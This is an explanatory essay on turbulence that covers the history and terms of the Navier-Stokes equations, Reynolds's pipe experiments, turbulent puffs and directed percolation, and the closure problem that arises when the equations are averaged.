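# Turbulence: why known equations have not yielded a theory, and whether neural network training is a similar case

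## What are the Navier-Stokes equations, and what is turbulence?

Turbulence is the irregular, eddying motion of a liquid or gas, as seen in rivers, chimney smoke and the air behind a moving car. Its opposite is laminar flow, in which the fluid moves in orderly layers. Both kinds of motion obey the Navier-Stokes equations, which are Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) applied to a viscous fluid treated as a continuous medium. Physicists have had these equations since the first half of the nineteenth century. Yet, as Eckert noted in *The Turbulence Problem* (2019), a history of the subject, they still do not understand the eddies in a river from first principles.

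### How Navier and Stokes reached the equations

In 1755 Leonhard Euler took a small cube of fluid and set its mass times its acceleration equal to the force from pressure on its faces plus any outside force, such as gravity. These equations, now called the Euler equations, leave out friction. Jean d'Alembert had already found the absurd result that a body whose front and rear have the same shape has no drag in a steady stream of frictionless fluid.

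In a memoir read to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 18 March 1822, Claude-Louis Navier, a French bridge engineer, added friction to Euler's equation. He pictured a fluid as molecules that repel one another, and assumed that the repulsion between two of them changes in proportion to the speed at which they approach or separate. Summing over all the pairs gave him one extra term in the equation. The result made little impression. Darrigol (2002), in *Between Hydrodynamics and Elasticity Theory*, counts four later discoveries of the same equation, by Augustin Cauchy, Siméon Denis Poisson, Adhémar de Saint-Venant and finally George Gabriel Stokes, each of whom justified it differently.

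Stokes, a Cambridge mathematician, presented his version in *On the Theories of the Internal Friction of Fluids in Motion* on 14 April 1845. He began by pointing out that the older equations assumed neighbouring portions of fluid push on each other only at right angles to the surface between them. In a real fluid, they also drag on each other sideways, which is why stirred tea comes to rest. Stokes assumed that the sideways stresses are proportional to the rate at which the fluid deforms, and that no direction in space is preferred. Darrigol points out that only one equation of fluid motion is compatible with those two assumptions. If the density is constant, the fluid's molecular make-up then affects the equation only through its density and viscosity.

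Navier himself soon gave up on his equation. It worked for slow flow in very narrow tubes, but not for the pipes that engineers cared about. In his solution, pressure loss was proportional to speed, while in those pipes it grew nearly as the square of the speed. He taught his students that experience was the only guide for ordinary pipes.

### The equations, term by term

For a fluid of constant density the equations are

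$$\frac{\partial \mathbf u}{\partial t} + (\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf u + \mathbf f, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf u = 0 .$$

The unknowns are the velocity **u**, which has three components, and the pressure *p*, at every point and moment. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official statement of a famous prize problem, uses the same equations with the density ρ absorbed into the pressure.

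The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Its first term is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed place. The second, $(\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u$, is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. For example, water speeds up as it moves through a narrowing pipe, even if the velocity at each point in the pipe does not change over time. The second term makes the equations nonlinear because it multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, so doubling every velocity makes the term four times as large.

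The terms on the right side of the first equation are forces per unit mass. The pressure term pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The viscous term represents friction, which smooths out differences by pulling the velocity at each point towards the average velocity close around it; ν, the kinematic viscosity, is the ordinary viscosity divided by the density. The last term, **f**, is any external force, such as gravity. The second equation means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it, so a parcel of fluid can change shape but not volume. At a solid wall, the fluid moves with the wall.

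The nonlinear term couples eddies of different sizes, and a sketch in one dimension, with the pressure ignored, is enough to see how. Let the velocity be a single wave, $u=\sin kx$. Then

$$u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = k\sin kx\,\cos kx = \tfrac{k}{2}\sin 2kx ,$$

a wave of half the length. Two waves with wavenumbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ produce others with $k_1+k_2$ and $k_1-k_2$, these act on the first two and on each other, and soon a whole range of sizes is in motion. In a linear equation each wave would evolve on its own, and one could solve for them separately and add up the answers. Here nobody can.

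Pressure causes a different difficulty. The equations contain no rule for how it changes in time; it has whatever value keeps every parcel's volume constant. Taking the divergence of the first equation (and supposing that the external force, like uniform gravity, has none) leaves

$$\nabla^2 p = -\rho\,\nabla\cdot\left[(\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u\right].$$

The solution of this equation at any point is a sum of contributions from the whole fluid, each divided by its distance from that point. The pressure at each point therefore depends on the velocity everywhere at the same instant, and no region of the flow evolves in isolation. In a real gas, the influence travels at the speed of sound, about 340 m/s in air. For a wind of 10 m/s, this is fast enough to treat as instantaneous, and the air's density varies by less than one part in a thousand.

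### The Reynolds number

How much friction matters depends on the speed and size of the flow. Suppose that the velocity has a typical value *U* and changes over a typical distance *L*. The nonlinear term, a velocity times a velocity gradient, is then of order $U\times U/L$. The viscous term contains two derivatives and is of order $\nu U/L^2$. Their ratio is the Reynolds number:

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{U^2/L}{\nu U/L^2} = \frac{UL}{\nu}.$$

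When air moves at 10 m/s past an object 1 m long, roughly a cyclist's speed and size, the inertial term is 100 m/s² and the viscous term is 0.00015 m/s², since the kinematic viscosity of air is about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ m²/s. Re is therefore about 670,000. This flow is the example from here on.

Friction still matters, however. The estimate assumes that the velocity changes over a distance of a metre, but close to the surface it falls from nearly 10 m/s to zero within a far thinner layer. Small eddies also have steep velocity gradients. Viscosity acts strongly in both places, however large the Reynolds number of the whole flow.

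The number has a second use. If one measures lengths in units of *L*, velocities in units of *U*, times in units of *L/U* and pressures in units of $\rho U^2$, then without an external force the equations become

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf u}{\partial t} + (\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u = -\nabla p + \frac{1}{\mathrm{Re}}\nabla^2\mathbf u, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf u = 0,$$

and Re is the only quantity left that distinguishes one fluid or speed from another. Two flows with the same geometry and the same Re are the same problem. Water has a kinematic viscosity of about $10^{-6}$ m²/s, so a stream of water at 0.67 m/s past the same object reproduces the flow of air at 10 m/s. Engineers rely on this whenever they test a scale model.

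At low Reynolds numbers, flow is laminar. As the number rises, the flow goes through instabilities and becomes turbulent. In an ordinary pipe, turbulence typically appears at Reynolds numbers of about 2,000 and above.

### What turbulent flow is like

A velocity probe in a turbulent stream records a jagged signal that never repeats, but the irregularity has structure. *The Turbulence Problem* (Ecke, 2005), an experimentalist's survey, reproduces a photograph of the eruption of Mount St. Helens, with a plume about 5 km across, and enlarges it twofold and then fourfold. Each enlargement shows finer billows that look much like the larger ones. In the air flowing past the one-metre object, eddies range from nearly the size of the object down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, with no gap in between. This matters to theory because, if there were a gap, physicists could average over the small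 eddies and treat the large ones separately, much as they average over molecules.

Turbulence also mixes a fluid, because eddies carry the fluid from place to place. Friction alone would take about $L^2/\nu$, or more than 18 hours, to spread momentum across one metre of air, while the stream covers the same metre in a tenth of a second. The ratio of these two times is again the Reynolds number. Frisch and Orszag (1990) estimate in *Turbulence* that eddies speed up the diffusion of momentum, heat or dye by a factor of the order of Re.

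Turbulence increases dissipation, the conversion of kinetic energy into heat. Ecke considers a garden pipe 3 m long and 2.5 cm across, fed at about two atmospheres. A rough estimate puts the water's speed at 40,000 m/s, almost 30 times the speed of sound in water, if the flow stayed laminar and only viscous friction balanced the pressure. Ecke's estimate omits a factor of 1/32 from the exact laminar solution, but including it still gives about 1,400 m/s. The real speed is about 10 m/s, because turbulent eddies carry slow fluid away from the wall and fast fluid towards it, which makes the velocity gradient at the wall much steeper and the resistance much greater. Ecke adds that a large share of the world's energy use goes into making up for losses of this kind.

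Finally, turbulent flow is sensitive to small disturbances. The equations are deterministic, so the velocity at one moment and the conditions at the boundaries determine the later flow for as long as the solution stays smooth. But two flows that start out almost identical can soon differ completely in their details, even though their averages still agree. An engineer who repeats a wind-tunnel run finds the same mean drag and the same typical size of fluctuation, but a different second-by-second record of the velocity each time. For this reason, most theories of turbulence have dealt with its statistics.

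Physicists call turbulence emergent because its regularities, such as how energy is divided among eddies of different sizes, belong to the flow as a whole and do not appear in any single term of the equations. The word does not imply any extra law of nature, though physicists and philosophers disagree about how much else it implies.

### Why physicists trust the equations

Early tests on slow flows supported the Navier-Stokes equations, which one might otherwise doubt because so little about turbulence has been derived from them. In 1850 Stokes calculated the drag of air on a swinging pendulum and matched an extensive set of measurements, although, as Darrigol remarks, he used a wrong value for the viscosity. Gotthilf Hagen and Jean-Louis Poiseuille had provided a cleaner test around 1840, when they measured the flow of water through very narrow tubes and found that the discharge grows as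 the fourth power of the radius. The equations give the same relation, provided that the fluid sticks to the wall.

These successes test only part of the theory. Bistafa explains in *200 Years of the Navier-Stokes Equation* (2024) that smooth flow in a straight tube belongs to a class of solutions in which the nonlinear term is zero. But that term is the least doubtful, because it follows from the chain rule of calculus when we describe moving parcels of fluid from fixed points in space, and it involves no assumption about what fluids are like. The physical hypotheses are that a fluid is continuous and that its friction is proportional to the rate of deformation, and the slow flows do test the second of these.

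For turbulent flow, the comparison has to be statistical. For example, Frisch and Orszag report that experiments and computer simulations both reasonably support the standard estimate of how fast turbulence dissipates energy. Later in life, Stokes held that Navier's equation was right, and that it had seemed to fail for large pipes because the smooth solution Navier had used was unstable. This is now the accepted view.

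A gas consists of molecules that obey Newton's laws, so it should also be possible to derive the fluid equations from their collisions. David Hilbert included this task in the sixth problem on his 1900 list for mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025) describes a two-step route. The first step leads from individual particles to the Boltzmann equation, which gives the expected number of particles at each place and speed. The second leads from the Boltzmann equation to Navier-Stokes, and mathematicians had already completed this step in several settings. The first step requires proving that colliding particles remain nearly independent of one another, meaning that repeated collisions within the same group are rare. Oscar Lanford proved this in 1975, but only for a time so short that most particles had not yet collided.

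Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, removed that restriction and completed the chain. They start from *N* hard spheres of diameter ε that collide elastically in a box where a sphere leaving through one side re-enters from the opposite side. The proof lets ε shrink and *N* grow while holding $N\varepsilon^2$ at a fixed value α, which sets how often a sphere collides. It then lets α grow until collisions are so frequent that the gas behaves as a continuous fluid. For a gas close to equilibrium, this yields the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations together with an equation for heat, valid for as long as the fluid equations have a smooth solution. Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, in part for this work. Searcy (2026), in *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*, calls Hilbert's problem resolved "at least in this specific case".

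The share of the box that the spheres fill is of order $N\varepsilon^3=\alpha\varepsilon$, which goes to zero in the first limit. Gao (2025), in *Comment on “Hilbert's Sixth Problem”*, accepts the mathematics but objects that the theorem therefore covers only dilute gases, not liquids or dense fluids. That seems right. Molecules fill less than a thousandth of the volume of ordinary air, so the theorem describes something quite like the air in the running example. In water they nearly touch, so the case for the equations there still rests on measurement and on Stokes's argument from symmetry.

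The Navier-Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, so they stop being valid when the flow changes over distances close to those that molecules travel between collisions. A molecule of air at sea level travels about 0.07 micrometres between collisions. The smallest eddies behind the one-metre object are hundreds of times larger, so the equations hold there, but they fail in rarefied gases. *Beyond Navier–Stokes equations* (2017) gives the example of thermal creep, in which a thin gas flows along an unevenly heated wall. James Clerk Maxwell added terms to the equations in 1879 to account for it, but there is still no generally correct successor to Navier-Stokes. Molecular motion may also affect turbulence, since Frisch and Orszag count thermal noise among the small disturbances that an unstable flow amplifies. The Navier-Stokes equations don't include this noise, so even a perfect record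 of the starting velocities would not allow anyone to predict the individual eddies of a real flow indefinitely.

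## When does smooth flow become turbulent?

Stokes suspected that smooth flow through a large pipe solves the equations but is unstable. In 1880 Osborne Reynolds, an engineer at Owens College in Manchester, began experiments to find out when such flow breaks down. He published the results in *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances…* (1883).

### Reynolds's experiment

Reynolds laid a glass tube about 1.5 m long in a tank of water and fitted a wooden trumpet to one end so the water would enter smoothly. The other end joined an iron pipe that left the tank and dropped about two metres to a valve. He let the water stand for hours, then opened the valve a little at a time while a thin stream of dye entered at the trumpet.

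At low speeds the dye ran down the tube in a straight line. At a slightly higher speed, the line suddenly broke up partway down the tube and coloured all the water beyond. Reynolds lit the coloured water with an electric spark and saw that it consisted of distinct curls. The suddenness surprised him, because he had expected weak eddies that would strengthen as the speed rose.

He repeated the experiment with tubes about 27, 15 and 8 mm across, and varied the viscosity by using water at 4 to 22 °C. The critical speed was proportional to the viscosity and inversely proportional to the diameter, so the breakdown depended on the Reynolds number alone (for a pipe, *U* is the mean speed and *L* the diameter). His formula puts the breakdown at a Reynolds number of about 12,800.

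That value held only in very still water. When Reynolds put an open coil of wire in the tube, eddies appeared at less than half the previous speed. He suspected that the flow was stable against small disturbances but unstable against large ones. If so, there would be a second critical speed below which even violent eddies would die out.

Reynolds could not find this speed with dye, because the water had to be churned up from the start, so he measured pressure instead. He fed water from the Manchester main into lead pipes through a joint designed to disturb it, let it settle over three metres, and recorded the pressure drop over the next metre and a half. At low speeds the drop was proportional to the speed, as in laminar flow. At higher speeds it grew as the 1.72 power of the speed. The change began at a Reynolds number of about 2,000, and in 1895 Reynolds gave the range as 1,900 to 2,000.

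Both values were hard to determine. *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (Avila, Barkley and Hof, 2023) reports that later experimenters kept pipe flow laminar up to a Reynolds number of 100,000. At high Reynolds numbers, even the Earth's rotation can noticeably distort the flow. Nautilus' *How Does Turbulence Get Started* calls the lower value quite possibly "the worst-known constant of nature". In 2009, the physicist Bruno Eckhardt found that Wikipedia gave it as 2,300 in English, 2,320 in German, and between 2,000 and 4,000 in Spanish.

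### Why the theory found no instability

The usual way to test whether a flow is stable is to disturb it very slightly. Let **U** be the laminar flow in a pipe, which is fastest at the centre and falls to zero at the wall along a parabola. Add a small disturbance **u**. In the dimensionless form of the Navier-Stokes equations, the disturbance obeys

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf u}{\partial t} = -\nabla p + \frac{1}{\mathrm{Re}}\nabla^2\mathbf u - (\mathbf U\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u - (\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf U - (\mathbf u\cdot\nabla)\mathbf u .$$

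The last term is the product of two small quantities, so linear stability analysis drops it. The remaining equation has solutions that keep their shape while their size changes as $e^{st}$. If $s$ has a positive real part for any of them, that disturbance grows and the laminar flow is unstable.

Kelvin, Rayleigh, Sommerfeld and Heisenberg all studied whether very small disturbances to a smooth flow grow or decay. In numerical calculations for pipe flow, they decay at every Reynolds number tested, up to ten million. Chen, Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Linear stability of pipe Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime*, proved that very small disturbances that repeat along the pipe decay once the Reynolds number is high enough. The theorem gives no figure for "high enough", so the belief that pipe flow is linearly stable at every Reynolds number rests partly on the proof and partly on computation.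 Yet the flow in ordinary pipes becomes turbulent at Reynolds numbers of a few thousand.

### Two routes that start from an instability

In 1944 Lev Landau proposed that turbulence builds up in steps. As the Reynolds number rises, the steady flow becomes unstable and starts to oscillate. The oscillating flow becomes unstable in its turn and acquires a second frequency, unrelated to the first, and so on. After *n* steps the velocity at a point would have the form

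$$u(t) = F(\omega_1 t+\phi_1,\ \omega_2 t+\phi_2,\ \ldots,\ \omega_n t+\phi_n),$$

where the ω's are the frequencies and the φ's are phases set by how the flow began. With enough frequencies the signal looks irregular. Eberhard Hopf arrived at a similar picture in 1948, using a model equation that he could solve.

Turbulence magnifies small differences, but two flows of this kind that start out almost identical stay almost identical, because their phases always differ by the same small amounts.

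David Ruelle and Floris Takens argued in 1971 that Landau's sequence would end after a few steps. They proved that an arbitrarily small change in the equations of motion can make a system with four independent frequencies chaotic. Chaotic motion is deterministic and may involve only a few variables, but it magnifies small differences exponentially. With Sheldon Newhouse, they later showed that three frequencies are enough.

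Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney tested the two ideas in 1975 on a fluid between a rotating inner cylinder and an outer one. They measured the velocity at a point with a laser and split the record into its frequencies. As they sped up the cylinder, three transitions each added a sharp new frequency. At a higher, well-defined speed, all the sharp peaks vanished and left a continuous spread of frequencies. In Landau's scheme, the peaks would have kept accumulating. Gollub and Swinney concluded that Landau was wrong about this flow and that Ruelle and Takens were perhaps right.

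But both routes begin with a laminar flow that becomes linearly unstable. This happens in the flow between two cylinders when the inner one rotates, and in a layer of fluid heated from below, but not in a pipe. Both routes also describe how a whole flow changes over time, whereas a pipe near the onset of turbulence contains turbulent stretches with laminar ones between them. Even when a flow does have a linear instability, turbulence can start without it. If only the outer cylinder rotates, according to *Beyond chaos* (2025), turbulence sets in at Reynolds numbers far below the one at which the laminar flow becomes linearly unstable.

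### How a stable flow can be upset

Linear stability guarantees only that a tiny disturbance dies out eventually. Before it does, it can grow a great deal. A pair of weak vortices aligned with the pipe, with strength *v*, lifts slow fluid from the wall towards the centre and carries fast fluid the other way. This creates streaks, in which the speed along the pipe differs from its surroundings by an amount *w*. A two-variable caricature of the process is

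$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{v}{\mathrm{Re}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = v-\frac{w}{\mathrm{Re}} .$$

On its own, each quantity would decay at the rate 1/Re. But if there are no streaks at the start, their strength is $w = v_0\,t\,e^{-t/\mathrm{Re}}$, which rises until $t=\mathrm{Re}$ and peaks at $v_0\,\mathrm{Re}/e$. At a Reynolds number of 2,000, the streaks become more than 700 times as strong as the original vortices. Streaks that are strong enough become unstable and break down into turbulence, a step that requires the neglected nonlinear term.

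If breakdown requires streaks of some fixed strength, the smallest disturbance that triggers turbulence should shrink roughly as 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number. Experiments with pairs of small jets in the pipe wall agree with this, though other disturbances trigger turbulence more effectively. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the threshold falls as 1/Re raised to some power between 1 and 3/2. Coti Zelati, Elgindi and Widmayer proved that a simplified two-dimensional flow with a parabolic profile is stable to disturbances smaller than roughly the 3/4 power of the viscosity, according to *Enhanced dissipation and stability threshold for the Navier--Stokes equations near Poiseuille flow* (2026).

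This explains why Reynolds could delay turbulence until a Reynolds number of 12,800 by keeping the water in his tank still, and why others could delay it further. His lower critical value is a separate problem because it concerns whether turbulence lasts once it has started.

### Puffs

In the narrower tubes, Reynolds had seen the disturbance come and go in what he called "flashes", some only a few centimetres long. Physicists now call such patches puffs. Near the onset, turbulence occurs only as puffs, and experimenters can detect them at Reynolds numbers as low as about 1,500.

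A puff travels at about the mean speed of the water. Laminar fluid in the middle of the pipe moves faster, so it enters the puff from upstream and supplies its energy. Turbulence inside the puff mixes fast fluid with slow and flattens the velocity profile. The flattened profile supplies too little energy to sustain the turbulence, so the eddies die away on the downstream side, where the parabolic profile gradually returns. A second puff less than about 20 diameters downstream of the first decays because the flow there has not recovered enough to sustain it.

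Experimenters long thought that a puff, once established, would last indefinitely. In fact puffs vanish abruptly, and at random. The chance that a puff survives for a time *t* is $e^{-t/\tau}$, the law of radioactive decay: an old puff is no more likely to vanish in the next second than a new one. The mean lifetime τ depends on the Reynolds number. Some early results suggested that it became infinite at a critical value, but Björn Hof and colleagues used a longer pipe in 2006 and found that it stays finite. It does grow extraordinarily fast. With time measured in units of the diameter divided by the mean speed, an empirical fit to the data is

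$$\tau_{\text{decay}} = \exp\left[\exp(0.005556\,\mathrm{Re}-8.499)\right].$$

This gives about 2,500 units at a Reynolds number of 1,900 and over 20 million at 2,040.

So no single puff ever becomes permanent. But a puff can also split, by shedding a daughter puff downstream, and this too happens at random. In 2011 Kerstin Avila and colleagues measured the mean time before a split and found that it falls as the Reynolds number rises:

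$$\tau_{\text{split}} = \exp\left[\exp(-0.003115\,\mathrm{Re}+9.161)\right].$$

The two curves cross at a Reynolds number of 2,040, with an uncertainty of 10. Below that value, puffs typically vanish before they can multiply, but above it they multiply fast enough for turbulence to persist, even though every puff is temporary. This is the "real critical value" that Reynolds had asked for.

At the flow rate where a puff of turbulence takes as long, on average, to die out as to split, the average time to each is about 20 million time units. In a garden pipe 2.5 cm wide, the puff would travel 500 km in that time, which would take about ten weeks, whereas Reynolds allowed his water only three metres to settle.

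Chaos theory does apply inside the puffs. The Navier-Stokes equations for a pipe have exact travelling-wave solutions at Reynolds numbers as low as 773. These solutions appear in pairs and are not connected to the laminar flow. In simulations restricted to symmetric flows, a pair of localised solutions appears at about 1,430, and one of them develops into chaos. Above about 1,545 the chaotic motion is temporary, because the flow can then return to the laminar state. Its lifetimes follow the same exponential law as those of real puffs. No one has yet traced the corresponding sequence for a real puff, without the imposed symmetry.

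### Turbulence as a contagion

Puffs also interfere with each other as they multiply, so the point where the two lifetimes cross only approximates the onset of turbulence. The theory for many puffs comes from statistical physics. In 1985 Kunihiko Kaneko studied rows of small chaotic systems that would each soon settle down alone, and found that together they could stay active indefinitely. A year later Yves Pomeau suggested that the onset of turbulence behaves like a model called directed percolation.

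In a simple model of an epidemic, each person in a row is either infected or healthy. At each step, every infected person has a probability *p* of infecting each of two people in the next row, and then recovers. People can catch the disease only from someone who is infected. The infection always dies out if *p* is below a critical value, about 0.645 in this version, but can last forever if *p* is above it. Goldenfeld and Shih (2016), in *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, describe the same model as bonds placed at random on a lattice, with clusters that grow in one preferred direction.

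In a pipe, turbulent fluid plays the part of the infected and laminar fluid that of the healthy, while the Reynolds number takes the place of *p*. Linear stability, which made the problem so puzzling, is what makes the comparison work: laminar flow cannot become turbulent unless turbulence reaches it from a neighbouring stretch. (Near the critical point the disturbances present in a careful experiment are too small to start new puffs.)

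The model makes a numerical prediction. Just above the critical point, the turbulent fraction of the flow should grow as

$$\rho \propto (\mathrm{Re}-\mathrm{Re}_c)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.276,$$

when turbulence can spread along one dimension only. The lengths and durations of the laminar gaps should follow power laws with exponents 1.748 and 1.841. These numbers do not depend on the details of the contagion. Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that they hold for any system that has a single inactive state, spreads activity only over short distances, changes continuously at the critical point and has no special symmetry. Nothing is left to adjust when one compares them with a fluid.

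Sipos and Goldenfeld (2011), in *Directed percolation describes lifetime and growth of turbulent puffs and slugs*, simulated directed percolation on a pipe-shaped lattice and reproduced the rapid growth of puff lifetimes. The first convincing measurement of the exponents came in 2016, from fluid in a narrow gap between two cylinders. The gap forms a closed loop, so the experimenters could wait as long as they liked. The turbulent fraction grew with the exponent 0.276 (*Beyond chaos*). Klotz, Lemoult and colleagues (2021), in *The phase transition to turbulence in spatially extended shear flows*, tested the two-dimensional version, in which turbulence can also spread sideways, and again found agreement with directed percolation.

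### Measuring the transition in a pipe

In 2016, Goldenfeld and Shih regarded directed percolation as "convincingly established" in pipes. But in their 2023 review, Avila and colleagues pointed out that no experiment or simulation of pipe flow had directly measured the exponents or confirmed that the turbulent fraction grows continuously from zero.

The obstacle was the length of pipe required, which Mukund and Hof (2017) partly overcame in *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow*. Because a puff's future behaviour does not depend on its past, they could replace each puff that left the pipe with a new one at the entrance, as though the pipe were a closed loop. At a Reynolds number of 2,020 all the puffs eventually vanished, but at 2,060 their number settled to a steady, low value.

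In *Directed percolation and puff jamming near the transition to pipe turbulence*, Lemoult, Mukund and colleagues (2024) measured how puffs affect one another by sending trains of up to 1,000 puffs past pressure sensors. A puff pushes its downstream neighbour away, and the neighbour's extra speed falls off exponentially with the distance between them, over about 12 diameters. A close upstream neighbour can also cut a puff's mean lifetime more than a hundredfold, while a close downstream neighbour makes it less likely to split. These effects disappear beyond about 100 diameters.

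They then put the measured interactions into a computer model that treated puffs as points in a pipe 100 million diameters long. The model had a critical point at a Reynolds number of 2,040.2, and both the density of puffs and the laminar gaps followed the laws of directed percolation. These laws apply only within 0.05% of the critical point, or about one unit of Reynolds number. Further away, the puffs jam into evenly spaced queues. The experiments could reach only this jammed regime, where they agreed closely with the model. A single direct measurement in the range where the laws apply would take about 100 years and a pipe 4 km long.

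Lemoult and colleagues come close to the "definitive resolution" they claim for the 140-year-old puzzle. If Janssen and Grassberger's conjecture holds, almost any model of short-range, memoryless puffs would give these exponents, so the simulation alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from measurements showing that real puffs meet the conditions, and from experiments that observed the exponents directly in flow between cylinders.

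### How far the explanation reaches

Recent work has turned to why puffs decay and split at the rates they do. *The Onset of Metastable Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2025) reports more than 14,000 simulations of the full equations at Reynolds numbers up to 1,980. There is a critical value below which puffs decay for a mostly deterministic reason, and the textbook equation for this kind of change is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(\delta+x^2),$$

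where *x* stands for the strength of the puff relative to a reference level and δ for the distance below the critical value. No steady state exists when δ is positive, but *x* moves slowly near zero and takes a time $\pi/\sqrt{\delta}$ to get past. The simulated lifetimes follow a square-root law of this type. Above the critical value a puff can persist until a random fluctuation destroys it, and lifetimes become far longer.

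Splitting is harder to explain than decay. *Mechanism for turbulence proliferation in subcritical flows* (2022) notes that physicists had no comparable account of it, and proposes that the flow passes through an intermediate state, a "split edge", as one puff becomes two. *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs* (2025) also looks for the explanation at such a boundary. No one has yet identified the rare events inside a puff that would explain the double exponentials in the two lifetime formulas, either.

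At higher Reynolds numbers, puffs give way to slugs, which are turbulent patches that expand. By a Reynolds number of about 4,000, they fill nearly the whole pipe. *Theoretical perspective on the route to turbulence in a pipe* (Barkley, 2016) compares the pipe to an excitable medium such as a nerve. A puff resembles a nerve impulse, after which the medium must recover, whereas the turbulence in a slug can sustain itself. Barkley's model reproduces the speeds of the turbulent fronts and the decay and splitting of puffs. The change from puffs to slugs probably matters more to engineers than the critical point, but it is gradual and has no universal exponents.

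The crossing at 2,040 was found 128 years after Reynolds's paper, and the equations did not change in that time. Much of the early theory was about when laminar flow becomes unstable, but in a pipe it apparently never does. Progress came when Kaneko and Pomeau asked instead whether turbulence spreads faster than it dies out, a question statistical physicists already knew how to handle. But directed percolation predicts only how turbulence grows above the critical point. The value 2,040 comes from experiments and simulations, and no one has derived it from the Navier-Stokes equations with pen and paper.

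## Why does averaging the equations not give the mean flow?

An engineer sizing a pipe needs only the averages of the flow, which repeat from one run to the next even though the eddies do not. In 1895 Reynolds averaged the Navier-Stokes equations, the first step toward solving for the mean flow directly, and found that averaging creates new unknowns.

### Reynolds's averages

We can write each velocity component as a mean plus a fluctuation, $u_i = U_i + u_i'$, where *i* stands for any of the three directions, and split the pressure in the same way. The mean may be an average over a long time or over many repetitions of the same experiment. The fluctuations average to zero.

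Averaging a linear term just replaces $u_i$ with $U_i$. The nonlinear term contains products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If the wind blows at 8 m/s half the time and at 12 m/s the other half, its mean speed is 10 m/s, but the mean of its square is 104 rather than 100. In general,

$$\overline{u_i u_j} = U_iU_j + \overline{u_i'u_j'} ,$$

where the bar means an average. Without an external force, and summing over any index that appears twice in a term, the averaged equations are

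$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial t} + U_j\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} + \nu\nabla^2 U_i - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\overline{u_i'u_j'} , \qquad \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_i}=0 .$$

These are the Navier-Stokes equations for the mean flow, plus one extra term. The quantity $-\rho\,\overline{u_i'u_j'}$, called the Reynolds stress, represents momentum carried by eddies. Eddies in a pipe carry slow fluid away from the wall and fast fluid towards it, so the velocity fluctuations along the pipe and away from the wall tend to have opposite signs. Their product therefore has a negative average, which means that momentum flows steadily towards the wall.

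The Reynolds stress has six independent components, so there are ten unknowns (three mean velocities, the mean pressure and the six stresses) but still only four equations.

### A hierarchy with no end

The missing stresses have an equation of their own. Subtract the averaged equation from the original to get an equation for $u_i'$, multiply it by $u_j'$, add the same expression with *i* and *j* exchanged, and average. Writing $R_{ij}$ for $\overline{u_i'u_j'}$, the result is

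$$\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial t}+U_k\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = -R_{ik}\frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_k}-R_{jk}\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_k} - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\overline{u_i'u_j'u_k'} + \Pi_{ij} + \nu\nabla^2 R_{ij} - \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

The first two terms on the right describe how gradients in the mean velocity feed the fluctuations, and they add no new unknowns. But $\Pi_{ij}$, which stands for averages involving the fluctuating pressure, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the destruction of fluctuations by viscosity, are both unknown. The third term contains an average of three velocities, which has ten components. The equation for that average contains averages of four velocities, with fifteen components, and so on forever.

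A single variable is enough to produce the same trouble. Let *x* obey $dx/dt=-x^2$, starting from a random positive value. Then

$$\frac{d\,\overline{x}}{dt} = -\overline{x^2}, \qquad \frac{d\,\overline{x^2}}{dt} = -2\,\overline{x^3}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \frac{d\,\overline{x^n}}{dt} = -n\,\overline{x^{n+1}} ,$$

and no finite number of these equations is enough to solve for the mean. Had the rule been $dx/dt=-x$, the first equation would have sufficed. Yet each individual solution is simple, $x_0/(1+x_0t)$, so anyone can find the mean by solving first and averaging afterwards. Averaging first discards information about the spread of *x* that its later mean depends on.

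This is the closure problem. To stop the hierarchy, a theorist needs a rule, called a closure, that expresses some average in terms of lower-order ones. One closure, proposed in the early 1950s, assumed that averages of four velocities follow from averages of two, as they would if the velocities had a bell-shaped distribution. McComb (2024), in *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?*, recalls that it failed because it predicted negative kinetic energy for eddies of some sizes.

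### Why the same step works for a gas

Viscosity itself comes from a closure. The mean momentum of the molecules in a gas obeys an equation containing a stress $-\rho\,\overline{c_ic_j}$, where **c** is a molecule's velocity relative to the mean. The equation for this stress contains averages of products of three components of **c**, just as in turbulence.

For gas molecules, however, physicists can justify cutting off the hierarchy. A molecule of air travels 0.07 micrometres between collisions, which takes around a ten-billionth of a second, so collisions restore a nearly bell-shaped distribution of velocities long before the mean flow has changed. The small remaining departure from that distribution is proportional to the local velocity gradient, and this gives Stokes's law of friction. The theory also gives the coefficient. For hard spheres, the kinematic viscosity is about half the mean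 molecular speed times the distance between collisions. With a speed of 470 m/s, this gives $1.6\times10^{-5}$ m²/s, compared with a measured value of about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ m²/s.

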